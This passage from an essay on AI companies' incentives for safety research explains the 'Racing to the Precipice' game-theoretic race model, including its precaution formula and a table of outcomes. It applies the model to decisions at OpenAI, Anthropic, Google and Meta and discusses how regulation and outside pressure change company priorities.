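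The model also assumes a single decision-maker with settled preferences. In practice, B may depend on who takes part in the decision, and Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI's daily work could have lowered it suddenly. A company that sells itself as careful has a higher B, because safety research also attracts customers and staff. Regulation instead requires a minimum number of chips for safety research, whatever the company prefers.

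### The race model

So far A has been a given, but much of the value of a faster product comes from beating a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assumed that this system would transform the world, so finishing first matters enormously.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

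Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. They first supposed that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts precautions slightly has a better chance of winning, but if it would have won anyway, it has made its own disaster more likely for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

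s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and if that comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Precautions (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, competition rather than recklessness leads teams to take risks. With five hostile teams, each accepts an 80% risk because any team that held back alone would probably lose to one that didn't. Teams take more precautions if they care less about losing, or if skill matters so much that cutting corners brings little advantage. They are also usually more cautious when there are fewer competitors.

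Surprisingly, disaster is least likely in this model when teams don't know how capable they and their rivals are, because teams that know they are nearly equal have the most reason to reduce precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3, because the second team could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. A leader whose lead is at least e takes full precautions.

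Anthropic's revised policy, which makes any delay depend on having a significant lead, works in nearly the same way, and OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors follows similar reasoning. OpenAI had foreseen the problem in its charter, a founding statement of principles that warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The shortened testing of GPT-4o before its launch date also fits the model.

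The model fits the closures of long-horizon teams much less well. In it, precautions slow down the system a team is building now. Superalignment was looking for methods that would make precautions easier to take, without slowing down any current AI system, and the model leaves out this kind of research. A company expecting a long race might invest in it to avoid having to choose between safety and speed later. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, accounts for this difference in time by treating races that will end soon separately from those that will last many rounds. Its safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while developers that ignore precautions bear the risk of an accident. The more of the damage a company bears itself, the less it gains by skipping precautions.

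People also behave somewhat as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with at least five rounds and an uncertain end, in which falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. OpenAI doesn't fit that result well. It ended Superalignment when other companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, while Google, which was behind, set up a safety organization in the same year. Meta fits better, since it split up its Responsible AI team while putting more resources into catching up.

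In the race model, the teams also differ only in capability, and each acts as one person. The model leaves out boards that can fire a chief executive, researchers who can resign and join a rival, and customers who prefer a careful company. Armstrong and colleagues considered agreements that could let all teams take more precautions at once. A law that set a minimum level of precautions for everyone would do the same without relying on trust.

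The interviews support the view that outside pressure changes what companies do, though unevenly. Rakova and colleagues found that most companies acted only after bad publicity or under legal pressure, and that some staff won arguments by asking what would happen if investigative reporters found out. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), which looked for cases where companies had changed their priorities, found that many people could exert such pressure but that it was not guaranteed to work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it carried fines, but some feared rules that treated every product alike. Most of the rules they had in mind concern existing products, such as fines for biased hiring tools, so they give companies no reason to study systems they hope to build years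 later.
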